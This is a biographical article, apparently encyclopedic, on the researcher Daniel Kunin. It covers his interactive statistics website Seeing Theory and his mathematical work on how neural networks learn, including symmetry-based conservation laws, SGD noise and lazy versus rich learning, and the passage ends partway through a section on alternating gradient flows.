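# Daniel Kunin: career, research on how neural networks learn, and public views

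## Brown University and the Seeing Theory website, to 2018

Daniel Kunin researches deep learning theory, the search for mathematical explanations of how neural networks learn. As an undergraduate at Brown University (class of 2017), he created Seeing Theory, a free website that teaches probability and statistics through interactive graphics. He then did a PhD with Surya Ganguli at Stanford University. According to *Learning Mechanics*, an April 2026 podcast episode from the AI company Imbue, he is now a postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, where his hosts are Mike DeWeese and Peter Bartlett.

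### How training works

A neural network is a function that takes an input $x$, such as the pixels of a photograph, and computes an output $f(x;\theta)$ through a chain of simple operations. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the weights, or parameters, which are the adjustable numbers in those operations. A large language model has many billions of them. Changing the weights changes the output for the same photograph, and training is the search for weights that give good outputs.

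That search needs a measure of how good the outputs are. The loss, $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$, is a number for how wrong they are, usually an average over all the examples in a dataset, and training tries to lower it. The standard method is gradient descent. The gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Gradient descent takes a small step the opposite way, in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and then repeats:

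$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)})$$

Here $t$ counts the steps, and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets how large each step is.

A single weight $w$ with the loss $(w-3)^2$ illustrates the rule. The loss is lowest at $w=3$. If the weight starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1, the slope of the loss is $2(w-3)=-6$, so the first step moves the weight to 0.6. The slope there is $-4.8$, so the second step moves it to 1.08. Each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 3. With a learning rate of 1.1, the first step overshoots to 6.6 and each later step overshoots further, in alternating directions, so the weight never settles.

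Discrete jumps are awkward to analyse, so theorists often study an idealisation, gradient flow. Make the learning rate smaller and smaller while taking proportionally more steps, and in the limit the weights move continuously, following the differential equation

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)$$

In the toy case the solution is $w(t)=3-3e^{-2t}$, so at time 1 the weight is still about 0.41 short of its target. Ten discrete steps of size 0.1 cover the same time and leave it about 0.32 short. Gradient flow therefore approximates what a computer does, with an error that depends on the learning rate.

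Computing the exact gradient means going through the whole dataset for every step, which takes a lot of computation. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples. The estimate is right on average, but the estimate from any one batch is a little off, so the weights jitter during training.

The initialization is the set of values the weights have before the first training step. Practitioners usually draw these values at random from a bell curve centred on zero, with a spread that they choose. The starting values can matter a good deal. *Gradient Descent*, a set of course notes from Data 100, shows a loss curve with two valleys, where a different starting guess or learning rate can leave gradient descent stuck in the shallower one. A convex loss, shaped like a single bowl, has no second valley to get stuck in, but the losses of neural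 networks are not convex.

It is hard to explain what training does to a network's weights, and why, even though the update rule fits on one line. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out that an experimenter can also record every weight, gradient and loss value during training. They say the difficulty is complexity, because the data, the network and the update rule interact to produce nonlinear motion in a space with as many dimensions as there are weights. In *Neural Mechanics*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) had already asked what, "if anything", can be understood quantitatively about that motion in large networks trained on real data. On the Imbue podcast, Kunin summarized the underlying idea as "learning is about movement" and added that physicists have spent centuries building tools for thinking about movement.

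### From biochemistry to a class project

Kunin came to Brown intending to major in biochemistry on a pre-medical track. According to *Interact with Your Own Education*, a Brown University interview from the spring of 2018, he realised at iGEM, a student competition in genetic engineering, that he needed more mathematics and computer science. He took his first computer science course in the fall of his junior year, planning to take only one. By graduation he had taken five more, worked as a teaching assistant, and changed his major to applied mathematics.

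Kunin traces his reasons for building Seeing Theory to an introductory statistics course he took with Caroline Klivans, a professor of applied mathematics and computer science. In *Seeing Theory*, a January 2018 article for the Brown computer science blog, he recalls struggling in the course despite a strong background in mathematics. He could not find the intuition behind many of the basic concepts and, as a visual learner, wished for something that would help him build it. The course was very probably APMA 1650, Statistical Inference I, since Klivans's course page, Brown University's *Teaching*, lists him as a former student of that course. Its first half covers probability and its second half covers statistics, up to confidence intervals and hypothesis tests, and the website later covered similar material.

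Nearly a year later, a web development course with the computer scientist Steve Reiss gave Kunin the chance to build what he had missed. The course ended in a group project, and one option was to build a set of "applets", small interactive programs, for a new introductory statistics course. Each applet was to reinforce a concept that students had already met in lecture. Kunin signed up for this project. His partners were Madeleine Johnson, a Brown computer science student, and Jingru Guo, who studied industrial design at the neighbouring Rhode Island School of Design (RISD). Together they built the first version of the site. Kunin credits Guo's presence with the project's emphasis on design, which he calls essential to its success.

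Kunin has also given a different account of how the project began. On the radio in his senior year, in CAI's *Websites That Will Make You Fall in Love With Statistics*, he traced the idea to a class on interacting with data in the fall of 2015. The assignment was to visualise data from his own research, but he had none, so he visualised a statistical concept instead. Brook (2017), in *The Visualizer*, a profile for the Brown alumni magazine, identifies that piece as an interactive Venn diagram explaining set theory, for which Kunin taught himself D3, a JavaScript library for drawing graphics in a web browser. Textbooks have always had Venn diagrams, as Kunin told Brook, but his let people change the diagram and put in their own numbers. The two accounts are compatible if the diagram came first and the website around it came out of Reiss's course. That is the most likely order, though Kunin's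 2018 article doesn't mention the diagram.

### The Royce summer and the later team

Kunin continued the project after the class ended because he won a Royce Fellowship, a Brown award that gives students $4,000 for independent research under a faculty member. He spent the summer working on the site full-time. The fellowship's 2016 entry for *Seeing Theory* lists Casey Dunn as his faculty sponsor. Kunin planned to create interactive visualisations of ten fundamental concepts, then test them that fall in college and high school courses with teachers at Brown, teachers at Hope High School and a group funded by the National Science Foundation. On GitHub, where he published the site's code, he identifies the group as STATS4STEM and credits both it and the fellowship with supporting the project.

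Two more members of Brown's class of 2017 joined the project after the first version. Daniel Xiang joined first, and he and Kunin then discussed adding Tyler Devlin. Xiang told The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown, RISD grads craft online statistics resource* that they "just sat there for two hours talking about the project" at a local restaurant. The team of four, which included Guo, continued the project in their spare time after graduation. By the spring of 2018, two were graduate students (Kunin had started at Stanford the previous fall), one worked at Yelp and one at Amazon.

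The team planned ten visualisations but made fifteen, in five units of three. They then wrote much longer explanations for the graphics, added a chapter on Bayesian inference, reworked the one on frequentist inference, redesigned the interface and drafted about 70 pages of a textbook. The final site has six chapters: basic probability, compound probability, probability distributions, frequentist inference (working out the properties of a distribution from observed data), Bayesian inference (updating beliefs as data come in) and regression analysis (fitting a linear relationship between two variables).

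### How the site teaches

Seeing Theory's *Basic Probability* opens with a coin. One button flips it once and another flips it a hundred times. Blue bars show the true probabilities of heads and tails, which don't change with the flips. The observed share of heads may be far from its true probability after a few flips, but it settles close to it as the number of flips grows.

Visitors can also make the coin unfair by dragging the blue bars. If someone sets the probability of heads to 0.7, the typical gap between the observed share and the true probability $p$ after $n$ flips is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, or about 14 percentage points after ten flips, 5 after a hundred and half a point after ten thousand. A student who keeps pressing the button can see the gap shrink without knowing the formula. The accompanying text is a little loose where it describes a fair coin's share of heads as "bound to get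 closer and closer" to one half, since any single flip can push the share further away. The law of large numbers guarantees only where the share ends up in the long run. The graphic is more accurate than the text because visitors can watch the share move both toward and away from the true probability.

The rest of the chapter works in the same way. For expectation, the probability-weighted average of a random quantity,

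$$\mathrm{E}[X]=\sum_x x\,P(x)$$

the visitor rolls a die and watches the running average approach 3.5, then loads the die by moving the bars for its faces and sees the target itself shift. For variance, the average squared distance from the expectation, the visitor draws from a deck of ten cards while a green running average approaches the blue true value, and can take cards out of the deck to change that value. In each case there is a fixed quantity under the visitor's control and an estimate from random samples that chases it. Beginners in statistics confuse these two all the time, so it is a sensible thing to put on the screen.

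Kunin calls such pages "explorable explanations", an idea he credits to the designer Bret Victor. In Communication Arts' *Seeing Theory*, Devlin said that most people who use D3 make data visualisations, which present information, while the team used it to make "concept visualizations", which present ideas. He added that lectures and readings run from start to finish, whereas a student can explore graphics along many paths. Kunin told The Brown Daily Herald that aesthetics is an important part of learning, and that for some students the best way into mathematics is through its beauty.

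None of the four intended the site to replace a course or a textbook. Klivans advised Kunin on which concepts students find hard, tried the site in her statistics courses, and introduced him to colleagues who might use it. By January 2018, two of the largest statistics courses at Brown were using it.

### Traffic, the Webby Award and the archive

Hardly anyone outside Rhode Island visited Seeing Theory for most of its first year. Kunin wrote to mathematics bloggers and data scientists, and early in 2017 a professor at Johns Hopkins University tweeted about the site. Three days later the site had tens of thousands of views, and the student server that hosted it had stopped responding. A fellow teaching assistant told Kunin about this during his office hours, and at first Kunin thought he had deleted something. *Brown University built this slick interactive site to make statistics less boring*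 (2017), which TNW published on March 1, was among the first press articles about the site. Seeing Theory also reached the front pages of Reddit and Hacker News.

The published traffic figures differ, mostly because the count kept growing. Kunin told Brook that the site had more than a million views in March 2017 alone. His article of January 2018 gives a total of over one and a half million, and Brown University's interview that spring gives over two million. For the busiest days, the interview gives more than 100,000 views and Communication Arts more than 150,000. If these numbers are right, about two-thirds of the traffic up to January 2018 came in March 2017, a pattern typical of a viral link. But Kunin also told Brook that about 40 percent of visitors came back, which he took as a sign that people were using the site for guidance and had not just come for the novelty. That seems a fair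 reading, though return visits only measure use. It would take a classroom comparison to find out whether students who played with the coin understood probability any better afterwards.

In April 2018 the site won a Webby Award, an annual prize for work on the internet. Brown University gives the category as "Best Education Website". The organisers call it "Education", in the Websites division, in their entry for another 2018 winner, TED's education arm (The Webby Awards' *TED-Ed*). TED-Ed won the category's People's Voice prize, which is decided by public vote, so Seeing Theory must have won the main Webby. The organisers published the year's results on April 24, in The Webby Awards' *22nd Annual Webby Awards Winners Announced* (2018).

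By then the team was already winding down. Kunin had told The Brown Daily Herald in February that they would fix the last bugs, hand the text to volunteer translators and "just let it become a resource on the internet". A Chinese version came out that spring, and Spanish, French, Hungarian and Arabic versions were in preparation. The site's home page now carries the notice "This site is archived for reference". The six chapters are still there, along with the draft textbook and a note that the team is currently working on it.

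## Stanford to 2021: symmetry and conserved quantities in training

Kunin began graduate study at Stanford in the fall of 2017 and took his PhD in the Institute for Computational and Mathematical Engineering. His advisers were Surya Ganguli and Daniel Yamins. Ganguli, a professor of applied physics, wrote his own doctoral thesis on string theory, according to his CV (Stanford University, *Surya Ganguli*). Yamins belongs to the psychology and computer science departments and runs the Stanford NeuroAI Lab. On the lab's website, Kunin said he studied the training dynamics of artificial networks and what they might suggest about how biological networks learn. Stanford University's *Daniel Yamins*, a faculty profile from the 2024–25 academic year, still lists Kunin as a doctoral student, with Yamins as dissertation co-adviser. By early 2026 Kunin was giving a Berkeley affiliation on his papers,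 so he finished the PhD between those dates.

His closest outside collaborator in these years was Hidenori Tanaka of NTT Research in Sunnyvale, California. With Tanaka, Yamins and Ganguli, Kunin published a 2020 paper on a way to prune a network, or remove some of its weights, without using training data. A year earlier, he had written *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* with Jonathan Bloom, Aleksandrina Goeva and Cotton Seed. It describes the points where the gradient is zero when simple networks are trained to reproduce their own input with a penalty on large weights. In *Neural Mechanics*, Kunin and colleagues cite both papers as earlier work on changes to the weights that do not affect the loss, and then treat such changes in general.

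### From a symmetry to a conserved quantity

Kunin and Tanaka contributed equally to *Neural Mechanics*, which they wrote with Javier Sagastuy-Brena, Ganguli and Yamins and posted in December 2020. It starts from symmetries of the loss. A symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the loss the same whatever the data. Write $\psi(\theta,\alpha)$ for the changed weights, where $\alpha$ measures the size of the change. Then $\mathcal{L}(\psi(\theta,\alpha))=\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ for every $\alpha$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $\alpha$, at the point where the change does nothing, gives

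$$\langle \nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta),\, v(\theta)\rangle = 0$$

Here $v$ is the direction in which the symmetry moves the weights, and the angle brackets denote the inner product, which is zero when two vectors are perpendicular. So the gradient is perpendicular to $v$, much as the steepest way down a hill is perpendicular to the contour line.

Under gradient flow, the weights move only along the gradient, so they never move in the direction $v$. If $v$ is the gradient of some function $h(\theta)$, then $dh/dt=0$, and $h$ keeps its initial value throughout training. Three common components of neural networks have symmetries of this kind.

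| Symmetry and component | Change that leaves the loss alone | Conserved quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Translation: softmax, which turns scores into probabilities | Add one number to all the weights from a given input to the scores | The sum of those weights |
| Scale: batch normalization, which gives a neuron's input mean 0 and variance 1 across the batch | Multiply all the weights into the neuron by one positive number | $\lvert\theta\rvert^2$, their squared length |
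| Rescale: ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 | Multiply the weights into a neuron by a positive number and divide the weights out of it by the same number | $\lvert\theta_{\text{in}}\rvert^2-\lvert\theta_{\text{out}}\rvert^2$ |

In each row the change cancels out. For example, adding $c$ to every score multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction $e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$ by $e^c$. The first law keeps the weights on a plane, the second on a sphere and the third on a hyperbola. Other researchers had already found the sphere and the hyperbola separately, but *Neural Mechanics* derives all three from one argument.

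Kunin and colleagues call the result "strikingly similar" to the theorem that the mathematician Emmy Noether published in 1918, which gives a conserved quantity for every continuous symmetry of a physical system. Their plain-language account compares it to an ideal spring, whose total energy stays constant. The parallel is limited because Noether's theorem applies to objects with inertia, where a force sets the acceleration, while in gradient flow the gradient sets the velocity directly. For example, a planet in a rotationally symmetric force field keeps its angular momentum, but weights on a rotationally symmetric loss move straight towards the centre or away from it because they have no inertia to carry them around it. In that case, the theorem in *Neural Mechanics* reduces to $0=0$.

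### A network with two weights

Take a network that multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$, and train it to output 15 when the input is 1. The loss is $\tfrac12(15-w_1w_2)^2$. Doubling $w_1$ and halving $w_2$ changes nothing, so this is the rescale case. With the error written as $e=15-w_1w_2$, gradient flow gives

$$\frac{dw_1}{dt}=e\,w_2,\qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt}=e\,w_1$$

and therefore

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(w_1^2-w_2^2\right)=2e\,w_1w_2-2e\,w_1w_2=0$$

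If the weights start at $w_1=4$, $w_2=0$, the difference of their squares is 16 and stays 16 throughout training. Infinitely many pairs of weights multiply to 15 and so fit the data perfectly, but only one pair of positive numbers also has a difference of squares of 16. The initial weights therefore determine that training ends at $(5,3)$.

A finite step with learning rate 0.01 breaks the conservation law. The error is 15, so $w_1$ stays at 4 and $w_2$ rises to 0.6, which makes the difference of squares $16-0.36=15.64$. In general, each step multiplies the difference by $1-(\eta e)^2$, so it stops shrinking as the error goes to zero. In this example it settles near 14.95, with the weights near $(4.92, 3.05)$. With a learning rate a tenth as large, training takes about ten times as many steps, each with a hundredth of the effect, so the total drift falls roughly tenfold.

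### Weight decay, momentum and finite steps

In practice, networks aren't trained by gradient flow, and the three quantities drift. To account for this, Kunin and colleagues add the missing features of real training to the differential equation one at a time. Weight decay, a standard practice that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, adds the term $-\lambda\theta$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the decay. Momentum replaces the latest gradient with a running average of past ones. To a first approximation, the weights then follow the same path $1/(1-\beta)$ times as fast, where $\beta$ is the momentum coefficient.

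The symmetry holds for any data, so the gradient of every batch is perpendicular to $v$. The noise from random batches therefore never pushes the weights along $v$.

Finite steps take more work. Gradient descent moves in straight segments, whereas gradient flow follows a curve. Kunin and colleagues borrow a technique from numerical analysis, modified equation analysis, which looks for a smooth curve through the actual steps and asks what equation that curve obeys. One answer, which David Barrett and Benoit Dherin had derived earlier in 2020, is that gradient descent closely follows gradient flow on a slightly different loss:

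$$\widetilde{\mathcal{L}}=\mathcal{L}+\frac{\eta}{4}\,\lvert\nabla\mathcal{L}\rvert^2$$

With weight decay and finite steps included, the equations for the three quantities can still be solved. The softmax sum decays as $e^{-\lambda t}$. The squared length of batch-normalized weights follows

$$\lvert\theta(t)\rvert^2=e^{-2\lambda t}\lvert\theta(0)\rvert^2+\eta\int_0^t e^{-2\lambda(t-\tau)}\lvert g(\tau)\rvert^2\,d\tau$$

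where $g$ is the gradient for those weights. The ReLU quantity obeys the same formula with $\lvert g_{\text{in}}\rvert^2-\lvert g_{\text{out}}\rvert^2$ inside the integral.

The first term is the contribution of the initialization, which shrinks over time. The second arises because, by the Pythagorean theorem, a step at right angles to the weight vector always lands further from the origin. Finite steps therefore lengthen the vector, while weight decay shortens it. When the two effects balance, the vector keeps its length and turns at a steady rate that depends only on $\eta$ and $\lambda$. At a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001, it turns by about a quarter of a degree per step.

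### Do the solutions predict anything?

Kunin and colleagues tested the formulas on VGG-16, an image-recognition network with 16 layers of weights, which they trained for 100 passes through Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs. They plotted the softmax sums, the squared lengths and the ReLU differences against the theory, and reported that the curves match "nearly perfectly". They counted 12,751 combinations of weights that their equations describe in the version with batch normalization. The network has well over ten million weights, so the equations leave out nearly all of the ways its weights change during training.

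Only the sums can be predicted before a run starts. The other two formulas contain integrals that depend on the gradient at every moment of training, and Kunin and colleagues computed them with gradients from the run itself. This makes the close match less surprising. Because the gradient is perpendicular to $v$, a real step without weight decay changes the ReLU quantity by exactly $\eta^2(\lvert g_{\text{in}}\rvert^2-\lvert g_{\text{out}}\rvert^2)$, so the formula has to work once the gradients are known. In the two-weight example, the first gradient is 0 for $w_1$ and $-60$ for $w_2$, which gives $0.0001\times(0-3600)=-0.36$, the drop from 16 to 15.64. The formula explains what makes the lengths grow or shrink, but a forecast would need a theory of the gradients themselves, which is the hard part.

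The forecast for the sums avoids this problem because the sums have no influence on what the network learns. Shifting the weights in front of a softmax changes neither the outputs nor the gradients.

The theory still made real predictions, including a striking one about momentum. When Kunin and colleagues combined momentum with finite steps, the equation for the sum of the final-layer weights became that of a damped spring. At their settings (learning rate 0.1, weight decay 0.005), the formula predicts that the sum will decay smoothly below a momentum of about 0.956 and oscillate above it. They tried momentum values of 0, 0.9 and 0.99, and at 0.99 the sum oscillated as predicted.

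### Noether's theorem with friction

During an internship at NTT Research, Kunin worked with Tanaka on making the link to Noether exact. Tanaka and Kunin (2021), in *Noether's Learning Dynamics*, begin with the finite step. A smooth curve through the steps of gradient descent approximately obeys

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2}+\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)$$

which is the equation of a particle with mass $\eta/2$ moving against friction. The step size supplies the inertia that gradient flow lacks. Physicists' standard tools then apply, with the loss as potential energy and the learning rule as the source of kinetic energy.

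Noether's theorem gives a conserved quantity when the kinetic energy and the loss share a symmetry. Shifting or rotating the weights doesn't change their speed, so the kinetic energy has those symmetries too. Multiplying the weights by a constant also multiplies their velocity, which changes the kinetic energy even when batch normalization keeps the loss the same. Tanaka and Kunin call this kinetic symmetry breaking, and derive an equation for how the otherwise conserved quantity changes. To demonstrate the effect, they trained two copies of VGG-11, a smaller relative of VGG-16, starting one from a scaled version of the other's initial weights. Both copies started with the same loss, but their loss curves then separated.

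The reason is that length controls the effective step size. Doubling the length of a batch-normalized weight vector halves its gradient, and the same movement turns the longer vector by only half the angle. The effective learning rate is therefore $\eta/\lvert\theta\rvert^2$. By the formula from *Neural Mechanics*, $\lvert\theta\rvert^2$ accumulates past squared gradients, so a run of large gradients makes later steps smaller. RMSProp, a popular optimizer (a rule for updating the weights), is designed to have a very similar effect by dividing each gradient by a running average of its recent size. Tanaka and Kunin work out the correspondence and propose it as one reason normalization stabilizes training.

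### Breaking a symmetry in transformers

Kunin returned to symmetry in early 2026 with Eva Silverstein of Stanford and Vasudev Shyam of the AI company Zyphra. In *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*, Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026) study why the optimizer Energy Conserving Descent (ECD) performs poorly on transformers, the networks behind language models. Silverstein had developed ECD with G. B. De Luca. ECD has no friction. The weights move as if they get heavier as the loss falls, so they slow down where the loss is low. ECD also needs less memory than the leading optimizers because it stores two numbers per weight instead of three.

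A transformer's attention heads set how much each token (a word or piece of a word) draws on the others by taking the inner product of a "query" vector and a "key" vector. Rotating both vectors together leaves the product unchanged, so the loss has a rotational symmetry in every head. Because ECD has inertia, this symmetry conserves angular momentum, which it doesn't do in gradient flow. ECD's total energy is fixed, so any energy that goes into rotation can't be used to lower the loss. Silverstein and colleagues break the symmetry by adding random vectors to the queries and to the "values", the information that tokens pass on. They redraw these vectors for every batch and never train them.

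They tested this on models the size of GPT-2, with 124 million weights, trained on 500 million tokens of web text. The table gives the best validation loss (loss on text kept out of training) from two random starts.

| Optimizer | Change in loss | Symmetry intact | Symmetry broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECD | −0.58 | 3.93 | 3.35 |
| SGD with momentum | −0.17 | 3.84 | 3.67 |
| SOAP | −0.16 | 3.49 | 3.33 |
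| AdamW | +0.15 | 3.38 | 3.53 |

The pattern fits the theory, since the only optimizer that gains nothing is AdamW, which adjusts each weight separately and so already makes updates that depend on the choice of axes. A slightly different version of the method lowered ECD's loss in all four random starts, from 3.88 to 3.39 on average.

Conserved angular momentum can't be the general reason ECD struggles on transformers, because changing the activation function helped more than breaking the symmetry did. The runs above used PReLU, a variant of ReLU with a trainable slope. When GELU, the more usual choice for GPT-2, replaced PReLU, ECD reached a loss of 3.17 with the symmetry intact, which is better than every figure in the table. With GELU, breaking the symmetry improved the loss by only 0.03.

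The average of the added query vector also gives each head a fixed reference direction. Tokens whose keys line up with that direction get more attention, and a researcher can list them. In one first-layer head, "Considering", "Given" and "Assuming" ranked near the top, while fragments such as "oll" and "oj" ranked at the bottom. On logic puzzles, the average gain across 12 ECD comparisons was 4.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 8.8. Silverstein and colleagues acknowledge that the gain is not statistically significant and that their samples are small.

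### When conservation fails

Other researchers have since counted the conservation laws and worked out what breaks them. In 2023, Sibylle Marcotte, Rémi Gribonval and Gabriel Peyré showed how to count the independent laws of gradient flow from the architecture alone. For two-layer ReLU networks, they found exactly one per hidden neuron, the difference of squared lengths.

*Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* (Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis, 2026) examines how the laws fail at large learning rates. It builds on a finding by Jeremy Cohen and colleagues that gradient descent often enters a regime called the edge of stability. There the curvature of the loss in its steepest direction hovers around $2/\eta$, and the weights oscillate across the valley instead of moving smoothly along it. In that direction, the correction term in the modified loss of *Neural Mechanics*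 is as large as the gradient, so it can no longer be treated as small. The step-by-step accounting stays exact, but the smooth curve no longer closely approximates the gradients used in that accounting. Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis instead use a smooth curve that follows the average of the oscillations.

One of their cases is the two-weight network. They prove that oscillation at the edge always pushes the two weights towards equal size, and that for a target $y$ gradient descent can only settle where

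$$\lvert w_1^2-w_2^2\rvert\le 2\sqrt{\frac{1}{\eta^2}-y^2}$$

The curvature at $(5,3)$ is $25+9=34$. At a learning rate of 0.01 the edge is at 200, so the solution is stable. At 0.06 the edge is at 33.3, so $(5,3)$ is unstable, and the difference of squares can be at most about 14.5 at the end of training. Starting from $(4,0)$, the first step reduces this difference from 16 to 3.04. The analysis covers only two-layer networks so far, and Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis leave open how many conservation laws still hold at the edge.

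In the outline of an October 2024 talk hosted by MIT (2024), the physicist Liu Ziyin wrote that continuous symmetry plus noise gives solutions that do not depend on the initialization. The two-weight network shows how this can happen. If the target varies around 15 from batch to batch, the error $e$ never stays at zero, and every step multiplies the difference of squares by $1-(\eta e)^2$. With a typical variation of 1 and a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.01, the difference halves about every 7,000 steps. Eventually both weights end up near $\sqrt{15}\approx3.87$, whereas gradient flow from the same start would end at $(5,3)$.

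## From 2021 to early 2026: noise, starting weights and learning in stages

The noise from random batches keeps moving the weights even after the loss has settled. In *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021) took five standard image-recognition networks, already trained on the ImageNet photographs until their performance converged, and trained them for ten more passes through the data. The length of each step stayed roughly constant, and the weights' squared distance from their starting point grew as $k^c$, where $k$ is the number of steps. In ordinary diffusion $c=1$, but here $c$ could be above or below 1, depending on the learning rate, batch size and momentum.

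To explain this, they modeled SGD as the motion of a particle with friction and a random force, and solved the equations for linear regression, where the loss is an exact bowl. The loss pulls the weights back harder in steep directions, but if the batch noise is stronger there by the same factor, the effects cancel and the weights move equally far in steep and shallow directions. In ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, the weights did move about equally far along two directions, although the curvature along one was six times that along the other. In the theory, the average squared step is also proportional to $\eta^2/(S(1-\beta^2))$, where $S$ is the batch size and $\beta$ the momentum coefficient. After Kunin and colleagues measured the constant of proportionality once, the formula gave the right speed for runs with other settings. This makes it closer to a forecast than the squared-length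 formulas in *Neural Mechanics*, which needed gradients from the run itself.

*Stochastic Collapse* (2023), by Feng Chen, Kunin, Atsushi Yamamura and Ganguli, found that noise can also simplify a network. The first three authors contributed equally. If all the weights into and out of a neuron are zero, their gradients are usually zero too, so SGD can't revive it. If two neurons in a layer have identical weights, every batch gives them identical gradients, so they stay identical. In both cases, the network has in effect become permanently smaller.

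The noise fades as the weights approach such a configuration, and this is why they tend to end up there. Suppose each step multiplies a weight by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. The average factor is 1.05, so the weight grows on average. But one step of each kind multiplies it by 0.9, so in almost every run it shrinks towards zero. For a single weight, Chen and colleagues prove that zero attracts a continuous version of SGD when

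$$\mathcal{L}''(0)+\tfrac12 D''(0)>0$$

where $D$ measures the noise and grows with the learning rate divided by the batch size. With enough noise, the weight can settle at zero even if zero is a local maximum of the loss.

In VGG-16 and ResNet-18, higher learning rates generally left fewer independent neurons, as predicted. The effect of batch size was more complicated than the formula suggests. Chen and colleagues also offer an explanation for the common practice of keeping the learning rate high for a while after the loss stops improving, then lowering it. In their runs, loss and accuracy had levelled off by 10,000 steps, but waiting longer to cut the learning rate led to better final test accuracy and fewer independent neurons. The two changes could have a common cause, but in a linear model they solved, the collapse itself improves accuracy because the weak patterns it removes are mostly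 noise in the data.

### Lazy and rich learning

Even without noise, the initialization can decide whether a network learns features at all. Theorists measure this with the neural tangent kernel,

$$K(x,x')=\langle\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta),\,\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta)\rangle$$

which says how much a training step on the example $x'$ changes the output for $x$. In lazy learning the kernel barely changes, and the network fits the data like a linear model with fixed features. In rich learning the kernel changes because the features do.

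The network with two weights from the previous section can do either. Its kernel for an input of 1 is $w_1^2+w_2^2$. Gradient flow from $(100,0)$, with the same target of 15, ends near $(100,0.15)$, and the kernel stays at about 10,000. The first weight hardly moves, so this is lazy. Gradient flow from $(0.1,0.1)$ ends near $(3.87,3.87)$, and the kernel rises from 0.02 to 30.

Earlier researchers had shown that large initial weights make learning lazy, and that in linear networks an imbalance between the layers can do the same. *Get rich quick* (2024), led by Kunin and Allan Raventós, showed that it matters which layer is larger. Their coauthors included Chen and Ganguli, as well as Clémentine Dominé and Andrew Saxe of University College London. The paper's simplest model has one hidden neuron, $f(x)=a\,w^\top x$, with incoming weights $w$ and an outgoing weight $a$. With equal learning rates,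 gradient flow conserves $\delta=a^2-\lvert w\rvert^2$, so the initial balance constrains the whole run. Each layer's gradient is proportional to the other layer's weights, so the smaller layer learns faster.

| Initialization | One linear neuron | Two-layer ReLU network, small initial output |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ large, $w$ small | Lazy: $w$ turns quickly, but the kernel barely changes | Rich, and the fastest |
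| Balanced | Rich: $w$ turns first, then both grow | Rich |
| $a$ small, $w$ large | Lazy at first: $a$ fits what it can, then $w$ slowly turns | Lazy, sometimes rich much later |

The top row is the surprising one. A ReLU neuron responds only to inputs on one side of a boundary, and the direction of $w$ sets that boundary. When $w$ is short, a small movement changes its direction a lot. This changes which inputs the neuron responds to, so the kernel changes. A linear neuron has no such boundary, and when $a$ is large, its kernel depends mostly on $a^2$. Since $a$ hardly moves, the kernel hardly changes.

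Kunin and colleagues then tried smaller starting weights in the first layer of networks that their theory doesn't cover. Image networks learned clearer edge detectors in their first layer, and networks needed fewer examples to learn an artificial task with hierarchical structure. A one-layer transformer trained on modular arithmetic sooner reached "grokking", the sudden jump in accuracy on new examples long after a network has memorised its training data. In that experiment they shrank only the embedding weights, which are less than 6 percent of the total. The theory covers nonlinear networks only if they have two layers, and it leaves out batch noise and finite step sizes.

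*From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) extended the exact solutions to two-layer linear networks with many neurons and many outputs. Dominé was co-first author, Saxe was co-senior author, and Kunin was one of the other authors.

### Dormant and active neurons

When all the initial weights are tiny, the loss often falls in quick drops separated by long plateaus. During each plateau, the weights are near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction, so theorists call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics. They had analyzed it for several special kinds of network, usually with a separate method for each.

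*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) proposed a single procedure, AGF, that predicts the order, timing and size of the drops in two-layer networks. Kunin's coauthors included Chen, Ganguli, James Simon, Giovanni Luca Marchetti of KTH in Sweden, and Nina Miolane of the University of California, Santa Barbara.

The procedure sorts the hidden neurons into two groups. Dormant neurons have weights so close to zero that they contribute almost nothing to the output. Active neurons have grown large enough to matter. Let $r(x)$ be the residual, the part of the target that the active neurons have not yet fitted, and let $\theta_i$ be the weights into and out of neuron $i$, whose output is $f_i$. The utility of a dormant neuron is

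$$\mathcal{U}_i(\theta_i)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\langle f_i(x;\theta_i),\,r(x)\rangle\big]$$

the average over the data of its output times the remaining error. Utility is high when the two match, because the loss would then fall if the neuron grew. Gradient flow moves each dormant neuron uphill on its own utility. The other dormant neurons have no say in this, since their outputs are too small to change the residual.

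Near zero, a neuron's direction changes faster than its size. If doubling a neuron's weights multiplies its utility by $2^\kappa$, the direction changes at a rate proportional to $\lvert\theta_i\rvert^{\kappa-2}$ and the length at a rate proportional to $\lvert\theta_i\rvert^{\kappa-1}$, which is much smaller when $\lvert\theta_i\rvert$ is tiny. For a linear or ReLU neuron, $\kappa=2$. A push in proportion to the length of a vector turns it by the same angle however short it is, so the time needed for turning doesn't depend on the initial size. Growth does depend on it. The length increases exponentially,

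$$\lvert\theta_i(t)\rvert=\lvert\theta_i(0)\rvert\,\exp\!\left(\int_0^t 2\,\mathcal{U}_i(\bar\theta_i(s))\,ds\right)$$

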